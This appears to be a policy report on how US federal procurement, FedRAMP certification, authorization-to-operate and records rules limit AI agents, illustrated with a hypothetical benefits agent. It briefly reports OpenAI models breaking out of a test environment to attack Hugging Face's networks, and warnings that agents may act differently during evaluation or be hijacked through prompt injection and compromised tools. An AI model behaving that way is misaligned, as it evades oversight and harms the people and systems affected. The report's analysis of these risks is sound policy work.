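# How US government procurement, security authorization and records rules limit AI agents

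## What an AI agent must pass before a US agency can use it

US federal agencies must buy, secure, run and document AI agents under rules that Congress and successive administrations wrote mostly for conventional programs, contractors and office files. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Someone gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a database search, an email account or a form it can fill in. The model picks a tool, receives the result, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or gets stuck.

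A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only produces text, and a person decides what to do with the text. Scripted automation, which federal offices tend to call robotic process automation, does act on other systems, for example by copying figures from an invoice into a ledger. But a programmer fixed each step in advance, and a case the programmer did not foresee will usually halt the script or cause an error. An agent acts on other systems and also chooses its next step. This makes it harder to approve, because officials can't read in advance everything it will do the way they can for a script. They have only the goal, the tools and some test results to go on.

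Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to check the incomes of people who receive income-based support. The agent looks up the income a recipient declared, queries another agency's wage data, and finds a higher figure. It calculates the correct payment, enters the lower amount in the payment system, writes to the recipient to explain the change, and logs what it did. A script would compare the two income figures and add every mismatch above a threshold to a caseworker's list. A chatbot would draft the letter after a caseworker pasted in the figures. The agent must decide more on its own: whether the two records concern the same person, whether a one-off payment explains the gap, and whether to check a third source before changing the payment.

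The case is invented, but agencies already use similar AI. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) describes Social Security Administration models that pick out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and others that flag probable errors for closer review. Those models sort claims for staff to handle, while the invented agent also changes the payment.

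Federal law treats an AI agent simply as AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, takes its definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. That definition covers systems that perform tasks without significant human oversight and systems that learn from data, so it includes spam filters as well as agents. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", but the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. A federal document with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

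### How rules written for other purposes limit an agent

Few of the rules that would restrict the benefits agent are about agents. Most create de facto limits, which are restrictions on what an agent can do that follow from a rule written for another purpose, such as data security or record-keeping. For example, Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act to spare the public needless federal forms. The Act requires agencies to get OMB's approval, after public notice and comment, before using some surveys, forms and other ways of gathering data. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) puts the wait at six to nine months. It might be sensible to resolve income mismatches by sending everyone concerned a short standard questionnaire. The agent could write it in seconds, but the agency might have to wait months for approval to send it.

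Some rules forbid an act. For example, federal policy reserves certain work for government employees, and if lowering this payment is such work, the agent may not do it, even if it calculates the amount correctly. An agent with write access to the payment system can still make the change, because the rule takes effect only through the officials who design the process, or who find the change later and have to answer for it.

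Other rules allow an agency to use an AI agent but make doing so slow or expensive. Brookings reviewed comments that companies and others sent to the White House science office about regulations that hamper AI. Respondents complained that federal security approvals rest on a single front-loaded package or a point-in-time assessment, and that a major change to a system typically triggers a new assessment. An agency whose vendor releases a better model every few months must then either repeat the assessment or keep the old model. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has said that buying and securing technology takes so long that agencies often get only outdated products, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The delay may help if other users find a model's faults in the meantime, but it slows both careful and careless uses.

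If an agent's account can read the payment system but not write to it, the agent cannot change a payment, even if misleading text in a document leads it to try. This technical setting blocks correct reductions as well as mistaken ones, and it does not stop the agent from using another account to send a letter telling the recipient of a cut that never took place.

One requirement can work in all of these ways. The duty to give each account only the access it needs begins as a written rule, takes staff time to apply, and ends up as a setting. The setting probably matters most for judging how safe an agent is, but an outsider cannot see it by reading the rule.

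### The order in which an agency gathers permission

For the benefits agent, the agency would collect its permissions in roughly this order.

1. Purchase. The agency buys the agent, or the model underneath it, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's contracting rulebook. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiates software prices on behalf of many agencies at once. Agencies rarely avoid this step by building for themselves: among deployed AI uses with a stated origin, Brookings found contractors involved in 72%.
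2. Product certification. If the agent runs as a cloud service, the agency must follow the processes of FedRAMP, a GSA program that lets agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud product's security. Its finding was an "authorization" until 2026 and is now a "certification". FedRAMP does not police the requirement. As FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page warns, officials who ignore it face audits by OMB, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's auditor.
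3. System authorization. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the catalogue of safeguards. A senior official of the agency then signs an authorization to operate (ATO), accepting the risk of running this particular system, with its data and its connections, for this particular purpose.
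4. Rules on use. An OMB memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, adds safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects. A cut in someone's benefits is an obvious candidate.
5. Record-keeping. The Federal Records Act obliges agencies to document their decisions and preserve the evidence, and the National Archives and Records Administration controls when they may destroy it. In August 2026 the Archives issued guidance on AI. As Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, it offers no single approach for every case, so the agency has to work out which parts of the agent's log to keep.

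These steps do not always happen in the numbered order, and some do not apply to every agent. A vendor often has its certification before any agency signs a contract. An agency that runs an agent entirely on its own machines has no cloud service to certify. Someone has to decide what the agent will log well before it logs anything. An agency can also get an agent without a new purchase, when a vendor adds one to an office suite the agency already uses.

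The contracting officer deals with a contract, FedRAMP with a product, the authorizing official with a system, the chief AI officer with a use, and the records staff with documents. None of these steps focuses on the agent itself, so whether anyone considers its whole sequence of actions, from the wage query to the letter, depends a good deal on how well those people communicate.

### What the 2025 inventory counts

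Agencies must compile an inventory of their AI uses for OMB every year, and it is the best public evidence of how much AI they use or plan to use. OMB published the combined 2025 edition on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 of these as having reached pilot or deployment. FedScoop reported that about 9% had already been retired. Benefits processing is a small share, with 56 entries in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's file.

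Brookings gives the same total but counts 41 agencies. The difference may come from agencies that had only commercial products to report. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only off-the-shelf tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Press reports also disagree about how much the number of federal AI uses grew from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive put growth at 105% and FedScoop at nearly 70%. Both used the same 2025 total but different totals for 2024. The 105% figure is based on 1,757 uses in 2024, which looks like an early count. OMB processed updates on a rolling basis, and by January 23, 2025, the total in its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* was 2,133. Growth from that total is 69%, which is the better of the two figures.

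Even 69% overstates the change in agencies' use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started reporting research uses it previously left out, and that there was no major change in actual use. Without NASA in either year, growth is about 51%. Agencies also differ on what counts as one use. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata, occasionally more than once.

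Much federal AI is left out of the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. Brookings adds that the figures do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that the Trump administration launched in 2025. Another exception may matter more for agents. OMB lists 20 common tasks that an agency may report collectively, once for the whole organization, unless a particular use is high-impact. Some of these are writing aids, but others are tasks that people now give to agents, such as booking travel accommodation, scheduling meetings, managing social media posts, handling help-desk tickets and implementing security controls on information systems.

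Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the separate file for such commercial tools named Microsoft Copilot, and that OMB had not asked the agencies what data those uses draw on or who oversees them. Ueland said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. If a vendor turns such a chatbot into an agent, the agency does not have to change its entry in the file.

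The individually reported uses do have a label for agents. In 2025 agencies chose each entry's technique from a fixed list that included "agentic AI". OMB's guidance does not define the label. An unofficial *Glossary* to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory explains it as AI that can take autonomous actions with limited human oversight, which is close to the definition of an agent given above. Agencies could choose only one technique per entry, although some other fields let them select all the answers that applied. An agent that runs on a language model is both agentic and generative, so agencies had to choose between the two labels.

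GSA's inventory has about fifty entries, many of them chatbots, and only one is labeled agentic. That one, FAS Vision Agentforce, is meant to answer routine customer inquiries and open cases when something is wrong with an order, and it was still in pre-deployment. GSA's ServiceNow Virtual Agent, already in use, helps employees look up answers to computer problems. It is listed under natural language processing, which seems right because it appears to be a chatbot. GSA has also deployed Gemini for Google Workspace for tasks that include "workflow automation" and labels it generative AI, but the entry doesn't show whether it ever acts as an agent. A tally of "agentic" entries would therefore count only what agencies chose to call agentic, which could be well below the number of agents.

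The 2024 form asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were no. Das and colleagues report that OMB dropped the question for 2025. That question was more useful for finding agents than the new label, because it concerned what a system could do on its own, whatever its technique.

An outsider also cannot use the inventory to check that an agent has been through the security step. In both years, agencies answered the question about an authorization to operate (ATO) for fewer than half of the entries that required an answer. At the Department of the Interior, the answer changed from yes to no for 52 uses that Das and colleagues could match across the two years. An ATO may cover a larger system that contains the AI, so a yes does not establish that any official looked at the AI itself.

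## Security certification of cloud AI products

If the benefits agent runs on its vendor's servers, the agency has to send the vendor people's income records. Under FedRAMP, which exists for this situation, assessors examine how the vendor protects data, and FedRAMP's staff review the evidence. The certification covers a "cloud service offering", meaning a packaged product such as ChatGPT Enterprise. It doesn't establish that the language model inside the product is fit to act alone, or that an agency is right to use it to cut benefits.

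FedRAMP now uses the word "certification" in place of "authorization". Each agency accepts a product's risk only for itself, by issuing its own authorization to operate (ATO), but many people inside and outside government thought a "FedRAMP authorization" meant the whole government had accepted that risk. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives this confusion as the reason for the change. The new term is part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect on July 4, 2026. Vendors previously had to piece the requirements together from long guidance documents and lists of frequently asked questions, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

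### Four classes and two routes

FedRAMP used to rate products Low, Moderate or High, according to how much damage a security failure could do. It now calls those levels Classes B, C and D, and has added an entry level, Class A. A benefits agent that reads income records would probably need Class C, the usual level for sensitive but unclassified data.

Class A certification requires much less. A vendor qualifies with an outside security assessment from the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, a common type of audit report in the software industry. The vendor must also follow a short list of FedRAMP's own rules, but FedRAMP (2026) does not require an independent check of the material the vendor submits. Agencies are not supposed to use a Class A product for more than 12 months unless the vendor is working toward a higher class.

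FedRAMP also has two routes to certification, Rev5 and 20x. Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of safeguards, relies mainly on documents in which vendors describe their security plans. 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, relies mainly on measured results that FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

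The indicators cover conventional security. Even a Class A vendor must address seven of them: logging changes, restricting network traffic, reviewing staff training, automating account management, using passwordless login, reviewing incident procedures and securing information. A service could do well on all seven and still host an agent that a misleading document can easily trick. One definition mentions generative AI, but only to bar vendors from using its output as a factual record of a system's state.

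The 20x route is still new. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules. Most other 20x certifications come from pilots that predate those rules. The table gives Will's counts as of November 3, 2026.

| Class | Earlier name | 20x certifications |
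|---|---|---|
| A | replaces "FedRAMP Ready" | 7 |
| B | Low | 12, all pilot |
| C | Moderate | 1 full, about 14 pilot |
| D | High | none |

Google's Gemini for Government is among the Class B pilots, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is among the Class C pilots. Nearly 100 more products had begun the 20x process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. The 20x products are a small part of the market. There were about 660 certified offerings in July, most of them on the older route. That total comes from a FedRAMP test of whether vendors answer its emails, in which 652 certified offerings responded and 10 did not.

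### What the assessment has to include

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the assessment to include every component that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a vendor can't get a whole product certified by submitting only its safer parts. "Handle" covers almost anything one can do with information, including viewing, changing and sending it. For the benefits agent, the assessment must include the model, the store where the agent keeps notes between steps, and the software that carries out its tool calls.

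"Federal customer data" means the data an agency or its users supply to the service, excluding telemetry and similar metadata that the vendor generates. An agent's log is hard to classify because it can contain both. A line recording that the agent queried a wage database looks like telemetry, but the wage figure it copied into the next line came from the agency.

FedRAMP does not cover software that a vendor delivers for installation on agency systems, unless the vendor and the agency share responsibility for running it. The rule gives "agents" as a typical example of such software. The word almost certainly refers to the small monitoring programs that IT departments put on laptops, since it had that sense long before language models. An AI agent that an agency installs and runs itself would fall outside FedRAMP for the same reason, but FedRAMP still covers any cloud model that the agent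 sends its prompts to.

Many AI products also depend on other companies' services, such as web search or computing power. FedRAMP doesn't require each of these services to have its own certification, but the vendor must document how it uses the service, why it needs it, and how it limits the potential effect on federal data. According to the change log of FedRAMP (2026), the program's public Marketplace has listed these services for each product since November 2, 2026, and shown which ones lack certification. For agents, this may be FedRAMP's most useful public page, because it gives outsiders some idea of where the data can go.

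### The presumption that a certified product is adequate

An agency still needs its own ATO to use a certified product, but federal law says it must presume that the product's security assessment is adequate, so that agencies don't each repeat the assessment. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules for agencies, an agency may not demand security material beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP.

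Suppose the benefits agency worries about prompt injection, an attack in which text inside a document gives the agent instructions that its user never wrote. The agency wants to see the vendor's test results. If FedRAMP doesn't require those results, the agency's security staff can't insist on them without a decision from the agency's leadership. They can ask the vendor to clarify what it has already supplied, and run their own tests. The presumption made sense when dozens of agencies were asking for the same encryption diagrams. It works less well when the question is about the agent's behavior and the standard package contains little about it.

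### How a vendor reports a change

An AI product changes every few weeks, so the rules on changes matter at least as much as the first assessment. Until 2026, a vendor had to request the government's permission and wait for it before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced an alternative in February that lets the vendor give notice and go ahead.

A significant change is one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of a system. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has the vendor sort each possible change by working through these questions:

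1. Is the change significant at all? If not, the rules don't apply.
2. Would it move the whole product into another class? That takes a new assessment.
3. Is it routine and recurring, like a software patch or an ordinary bug fix? The vendor makes the change without notice.
4. Does it bring substantive new security risks that need assessment in depth? If so, it is "transformative".
5. Any other significant change is "adaptive".

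For an adaptive change, the vendor has to notify FedRAMP and the agencies that use the product within 10 business days after finishing. For a transformative change, the vendor has to announce its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and its final plans at least 10 business days before starting. It then has to report within 5 business days after finishing and within 5 business days after verifying the result. It has 30 business days after finishing to update user guides and similar documents. If some of the security decisions need human judgment, the vendor should hire an outside assessor to review the plan beforehand.

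The vendor decides which category a change falls into. It has to explain the choice in the notice, attach its impact analysis, name the person who approved the change, and keep records that FedRAMP can audit. But nobody in government has to agree before the change goes live. Agencies must let certified products follow FedRAMP's rules, so an agency that dislikes a change can complain or stop using the product, but it cannot veto the change. FedRAMP can require a vendor to get advance approval only through a special agreement, such as a corrective action plan.

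In an emergency, a vendor may make even a transformative change first and send the paperwork afterwards. The notification rules apply only to Classes B, C and D, so a vendor with a Class A product could add a new agent feature without sending any of these notices. The 12-month guideline is the main protection against an agency relying on a Class A product for long.

The rules have applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026. Products that were already certified must comply from January 1, 2027, with grace periods. Until then, many vendors can choose between the old process and the new one.

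### Three changes on a calendar

Suppose the vendor of the benefits agent wants to make three changes, each starting and finishing on Monday, April 5, 2027. No federal holiday falls in the relevant weeks, so five business days equal one calendar week.

In the first change, the vendor puts a much more capable model behind the same agent. FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include adding models to an approved AI service "without exposing federal customer data to new services", which fits this case because the new model runs on the same servers. The vendor must notify the agency by April 19, but by then the agent may have spent two weeks deciding benefit cases with a model that nobody at the agency has tested. If the vendor only swaps in a slightly improved version of the old model as part of a regular release cycle, it could plausibly call the change routine and send no notice.

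Next, the vendor connects the agent to an outside service that checks addresses and employers, so that the agent can tell whether two records concern the same person. The service will receive names and addresses from the agency's files. FedRAMP's examples of transformative changes include a new AI capability that affects federal customer data differently from existing ones, for instance through a new third-party service. The vendor must announce its initial plans by February 22 and its final plans by March 22, and report completion by April 12. If it finishes verification on April 16, it must report the results by April 23 and provide the updated user guide by May 17. If the agency's own programmers connected the tool instead, the product wouldn't have changed, so FedRAMP's notices wouldn't apply and the change would be handled under the agency's ATO.

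The last change lets the agent send email itself. Until now it has drafted messages in the agency's mailbox, and a caseworker has sent them. None of FedRAMP's examples settles whether this change is transformative or adaptive. A cautious vendor would call it transformative because the agent can now disclose income data to anyone with an email address. Another vendor could call it adaptive because the mail service was already in the assessment and already transmitted the same kind of data.

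| Change on April 5, 2027 | Likely category | First notice due |
|---|---|---|
| More capable model | adaptive | April 19 |
| New outside service that receives agency data | transformative | February 22 |
| Power to send email | either | February 22 or April 19 |

The agency's first warning of the email change therefore shifts by eight weeks depending on how the vendor reads the rules. Yet this is the change a benefits recipient would notice first, because a wrong message about a benefit cut can now go out before any caseworker has seen it.

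### Why the categories follow the data

The vendor must give six weeks' notice of the address service because a new company will hold federal data, but it need not give notice of the stronger model, which may change the agent's behavior far more. The rest of the rulebook also puts data protection ahead of agent behavior. FedRAMP (2026) defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. For the worst incidents in Class D, the vendor must send a first report within 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Under this definition, an agent that securely sends a thousand mistaken letters to the right addresses might not cause a reportable incident.

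A vendor could still decide that adding a model with much better hacking skills is a transformative change, since one of FedRAMP's tests is whether a change "alters the service risk profile". But the example about adding models is specific, and a vendor in a hurry will presumably rely on it.

A good defense of the design is that an assessor can establish, before release, which servers and companies will receive a piece of data, while nobody can establish in the same way what a new model will do across every task agencies might give it. A model can also do harm only through the access it has, and the agency, not the vendor, decides on that access. FedRAMP called its old process for requesting permission one of the largest historical incentives for vendors to build separate government versions of their products, which then fall behind the commercial ones. Under a capability test, agencies might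 spend months using older models that make more mistakes.

This argument is persuasive for a chatbot or an agent with few tools. It weakens as models get better at finding ways around limits on their access, because the limits that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. It also depends on the agency reacting in time, which is hard if the notice arrives two weeks after the model. The rules allow vendors to give notice on the day of release but don't require it, though it would take a vendor little effort.

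### GPT-5.6 reached agencies in a day

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public on July 9, 2026. Federal customers had access to them one day later, a company spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. OpenAI needed no new certification because it added the models to ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, which had both held a FedRAMP certification since April. Programmers use the API platform to connect their own software to the models. By late July, staff across the Department of Health and Human Services could use several of the models, including Sol, the most powerful.

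Nextgov/FCW did not report how OpenAI classified the change, but the dates suggest that it was not transformative. Thirty business days before July 10 was late May, about a month before OpenAI showed the models even to a select group of partners. When OpenAI (2026) announced the certification in April, it said it would expand the supported features through significant-change notices.

The case is a good test of the rule because, in the same summer, a combination of OpenAI models that included Sol broke out of a testing environment and carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under FedRAMP's definition, the attack would be reportable only if it affected federal customer data or was likely to. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, responded in a July 23 speech by telling AI developers who approach security that way, "I don't want you in the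 federal marketplace". OpenAI's product still had its pilot Class C certification in November. The attack counts against the assumption that a stronger model with the same access carries the same risk, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Enterprise was insecure for agencies, since it began in a testing environment.

Amazon was slower to offer the same models. It made Terra and Luna available in GovCloud, its separate cloud regions for government customers, on August 24, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That was 46 days after the public release, and the announcement doesn't mention Sol. The delay might come from engineering, Amazon's agreement with OpenAI or stricter requirements in GovCloud. FedRAMP's notice periods alone can't explain it, because OpenAI completed the same step in a day.

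### Agent features missing from the government version

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can gather context from a user's connected apps and files, on the same day as GPT-5.6 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Federal users got GPT-5.6 the next day, but not the agent. In early October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* still said the government version of ChatGPT supported only "Chat mode" and listed "Work mode" as coming soon.

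The same help page records other gaps:

- Web search works offline. The model searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored, so results can be out of date and some addresses may not open. An agent that has to check today's version of a regulation can't rely on it.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works from the command line, but only in one exact version and with a configuration file that the customer may not modify. The desktop app had reached some government customers. The extension for code editors was due in the fall. In April OpenAI had promised agencies access to the cloud version of Codex "soon".
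- The programming interface offers six methods and the latest family of models. Older models are not available, so an agency that tested its agent on last year's model can't count on keeping it.

These are probably the most direct limits that FedRAMP places on agents, even though no FedRAMP rule forbids any of the features. Live web search can evidently pass, since Perplexity's certified product includes it. The features an agency gets depend on which ones the vendor has put through the process. Work mode could plausibly count as a transformative change because it connects the model to other apps and files, but the notice period explains only part of the delay. If OpenAI had given notice on launch day, the 30 business days would have ended on August 20. The rest of the delay is presumably due to engineering, gathering evidence, and the company's own priorities.

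An agency with good programmers can get around the gap. They can use the same models through the interface and write the loop that turns a model into an agent, with whatever tools they choose. The agency is then responsible for that software, which no FedRAMP assessor has seen. The missing feature therefore mostly holds back offices that would have used a ready-made agent, and it isn't clear that leaving it out is safer.

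### What the reviews cost and how good they are

The average cost of a certification is unknown. Estimates that six agencies and 13 cloud vendors gave the Government Accountability Office (GAO) ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because OMB had not specified which costs to track. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) also found that vendors struggled to find an agency willing to sponsor them, and that nine agencies were using cloud services without FedRAMP's approval. OpenAI or Google can easily afford millions, but a cost that high could keep out a small company with a good specialized agent for work such as benefits. FedRAMP 20x removes the need for a sponsor, which should help smaller vendors.

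FedRAMP approvals have become much faster. At the start of fiscal year 2025, final approvals were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had been approved in 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025). By July 2026 the total was about 660, nearly double that. Even so, demand has exceeded review capacity. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first 20x pilot received 26 complete packages, of which 13 were fully reviewed in that phase. It lists the government shutdown of late 2025 as a cause.

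The most detailed evidence on quality comes from a March 2026 ProPublica investigation into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. From 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. They suggested starting with email and, by one reviewer's account, never moved on to other services. FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023, after 480 hours of review. Waterman restarted it the next year with a new team, which examined only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, in large part because agencies, including the Justice Department, already depended on it. The approval came with a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

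ProPublica also reported that the assessment firms, which Microsoft hired and paid, had privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its liaison with FedRAMP said there was no standard for the diagrams. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP has since strengthened its oversight and that professional auditors have no inherent conflict of interest when vendors pay for their own assessments.

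This case covers one product reviewed under the older process, and several of the sources are anonymous, so it can't establish how good a typical review is. But the internal documents are hard to dismiss. If reviewers couldn't trace how data moves through an email service, they will find it harder to trace an agent that reads the email, searches the files and decides what to pass to which tool. The automated measurements in 20x may trace data better than diagrams did, but FedRAMP has few people to do the checking, with roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

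GSA also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. That division of labor is defensible, but it is in tension with a rule that discourages agencies from asking for more information. It also depends on agencies having the staff to read what they receive. In *Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out three key security practices for only three of the systems. It also found that some agencies had not fully carried out continuous monitoring of their security controls. The same staff would have to find time to review a notice that the model behind the benefits agent changed two weeks ago.

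## An agency's authorization to operate

FedRAMP certification gives an agency evidence about a vendor's cloud product. In the authorization to operate (ATO), the agency's authorizing official accepts the risk in writing and is accountable for it. The ATO covers the product as the agency will use it, with the agency's own data, accounts, connections, staff and procedures.

Using authorized software for another mission, with other staff and procedures, currently requires a separate ATO, because the official's approval covers how people use the software. If the benefits agency had already authorized the same commercial agent to sort its employees' travel claims, it would still need a new decision before giving the agent access to income records and the payment system. *Outpaced* (Carroll 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that program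 managers and vendors often mistakenly assume that a place on an approved software list or another program's ATO covers their own use.

Tying the approval to one use suits agents fairly well. The difficulty is in what the official can find out before signing.

### The benefits agent in NIST's process

Agencies make the decision through the Risk Management Framework. NIST published the current version, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, in 2018, almost four years before ChatGPT was released. In a preparatory step, the agency assigns roles and draws the authorization boundary (the line around the components that the ATO covers). Six main steps follow.

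**Categorize.** Staff rate the system by the damage it would cause if its information were leaked, corrupted or made unavailable. The most sensitive information sets the rating for the whole system. The official can use the rating to judge how much harm a failure could do, but not how likely the agent is to misread a wage record.

**Select controls.** NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000 security controls, and agencies are supposed to tailor their selection to the mission. For the benefits agent, staff would probably choose logging, limits on its account and a procedure for approving changes. The official then knows which safeguards to expect. The selection will include a cap on how many payments the agent may change in a day only if someone thinks of it.

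In the **implement** step, engineers put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan. The plan lets the official see which model, tools and account the agent uses, but it can't list the choices the agent will make. Some of the controls usually exist already. Carroll reports that an application designed for one of the government's pre-secured platforms can inherit more than 80% of its required controls, such as firewalls and physical security. Most of the safeguards specific to the agent would have to come from the remaining controls.

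**Assess.** Assessors check whether the controls work as intended. They can confirm that the agent's account cannot open unrelated files and that the log records each tool call, but they could pass every control without finding out whether the agent lowers the right payments. The quality of assessments also varies a lot. According to Carroll, methods range from a phone conversation to a physical audit.

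**Authorize.** The authorizing official reads the assessment and the plan for fixing known weaknesses, then accepts the risk or refuses. Because the agent handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package first. The authorizing official can attach conditions, such as requiring a caseworker to approve every reduction, and an end date, such as having the ATO lapse after six months. This step is the best opportunity to limit the agent as a whole, but the official must rely on what the earlier steps uncovered.

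In the **Monitor** step, staff track changes and keep reassessing the controls. The authorizing official can now learn how the agent handles real cases, if someone checks its decisions as well as looking for break-ins. NIST warns that changes by outside providers can be difficult to detect. Replacing the model behind the agent is one such change, and FedRAMP's rules let a vendor report it afterward.

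### An agent that works in four systems

The benefits agent works in the agency's case files, another agency's wage database, the payment system and a mail service. NIST's glossary definition of *system boundary* excludes connected systems that are separately authorized. If each of these four systems has its own ATO, the agent's own boundary would contain little more than the model service, the software that carries out its tool calls, and its stored notes.

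Suppose a clerical error has put one person's wages in another person's record. The wage database returns the record, and the agent accepts the figure as correct and lowers the payment, using an account that has permission to do so. The mail service then delivers the letter. All four systems have worked as authorized, but someone has lost part of their income. The mistake lies in the agent's decision to accept the record and act on it. The official who authorized the agent may have no authority over the systems where the damage occurs.

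The framework requires agencies to consider the risks of outside connections, but an official who finds each connection acceptable can still miss what happens when an agent uses them one after another. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and with Canadian, British and New Zealand counterparts, gives a hypothetical example. An organization lets an agent handle procurement and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. A system-by-system review would quickly approve a low-risk tool like this one.

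It is probably better to keep the agent's boundary small, list its permitted tools in the conditions of the ATO, and have the official responsible for the payment system agree to the agent as a user. A boundary around everything the agent uses would include the wage database, which belongs to another agency, and the components inside a boundary should generally be under the same management. NIST also warns that overly broad boundaries make the process needlessly complex. The framework allows the narrower approach, but it requires cooperation between officials who otherwise have little reason to talk to each other.

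### What a test before approval can establish

Suppose assessors do test the agent's judgment on 300 realistic cases, and it gets all of them right. That supports 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. If the agent then handles 100,000 cases a year, it could still make almost 1,000 wrong decisions annually.

Even that estimate assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones and that the agent stays the same. An agent that makes six calls on a case with four tools can choose among 4,096 sequences of tools, and a fifth tool raises the number to 15,625. Most of those sequences would be pointless, but assessors can't be sure which ones the agent will try. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their guidance that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences, which can turn a minor error into a major one. They also warn that agents may change their behavior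 during evaluation. Running 3,000 test cases instead of 300 doesn't solve that problem, because the agent might behave well in all of them.

A test before approval is still worth doing because it can show that an agent performs poorly, which is reason enough to refuse authorization. Passing the test is a much weaker reason to let the agent run without further review for three years, the usual maximum term of an ATO.

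### The official who accepts the risk

Under NIST's framework, the authorizing official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk to other officials. Contractors may carry out the assessment but cannot issue the ATO. The rule is meant to ensure that a particular person has thought about the risk and will answer for it.

Carroll describes military officials who may each be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Since they can't know every technology in the queue, they tend to judge a program by whether its paperwork looks complete and familiar. Their assessors also struggle with unfamiliar technology, and some have asked for physical hardware documents for systems that run in the cloud. Carroll expects AI to widen this gap in expertise. Such an official may know that the benefits agent has passed 300 controls but not that it sometimes confuses people with similar names.

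Carroll argues that the security law directs officials' attention to preventing data breaches, so an official could do the job as usually understood without ever asking about wrongly reduced payments. The signature still has some value because it gives one person both a reason to ask questions and the power to stop the system. It works best when the official has few enough systems to read about each one.

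### How the Pentagon authorized 103,000 agents

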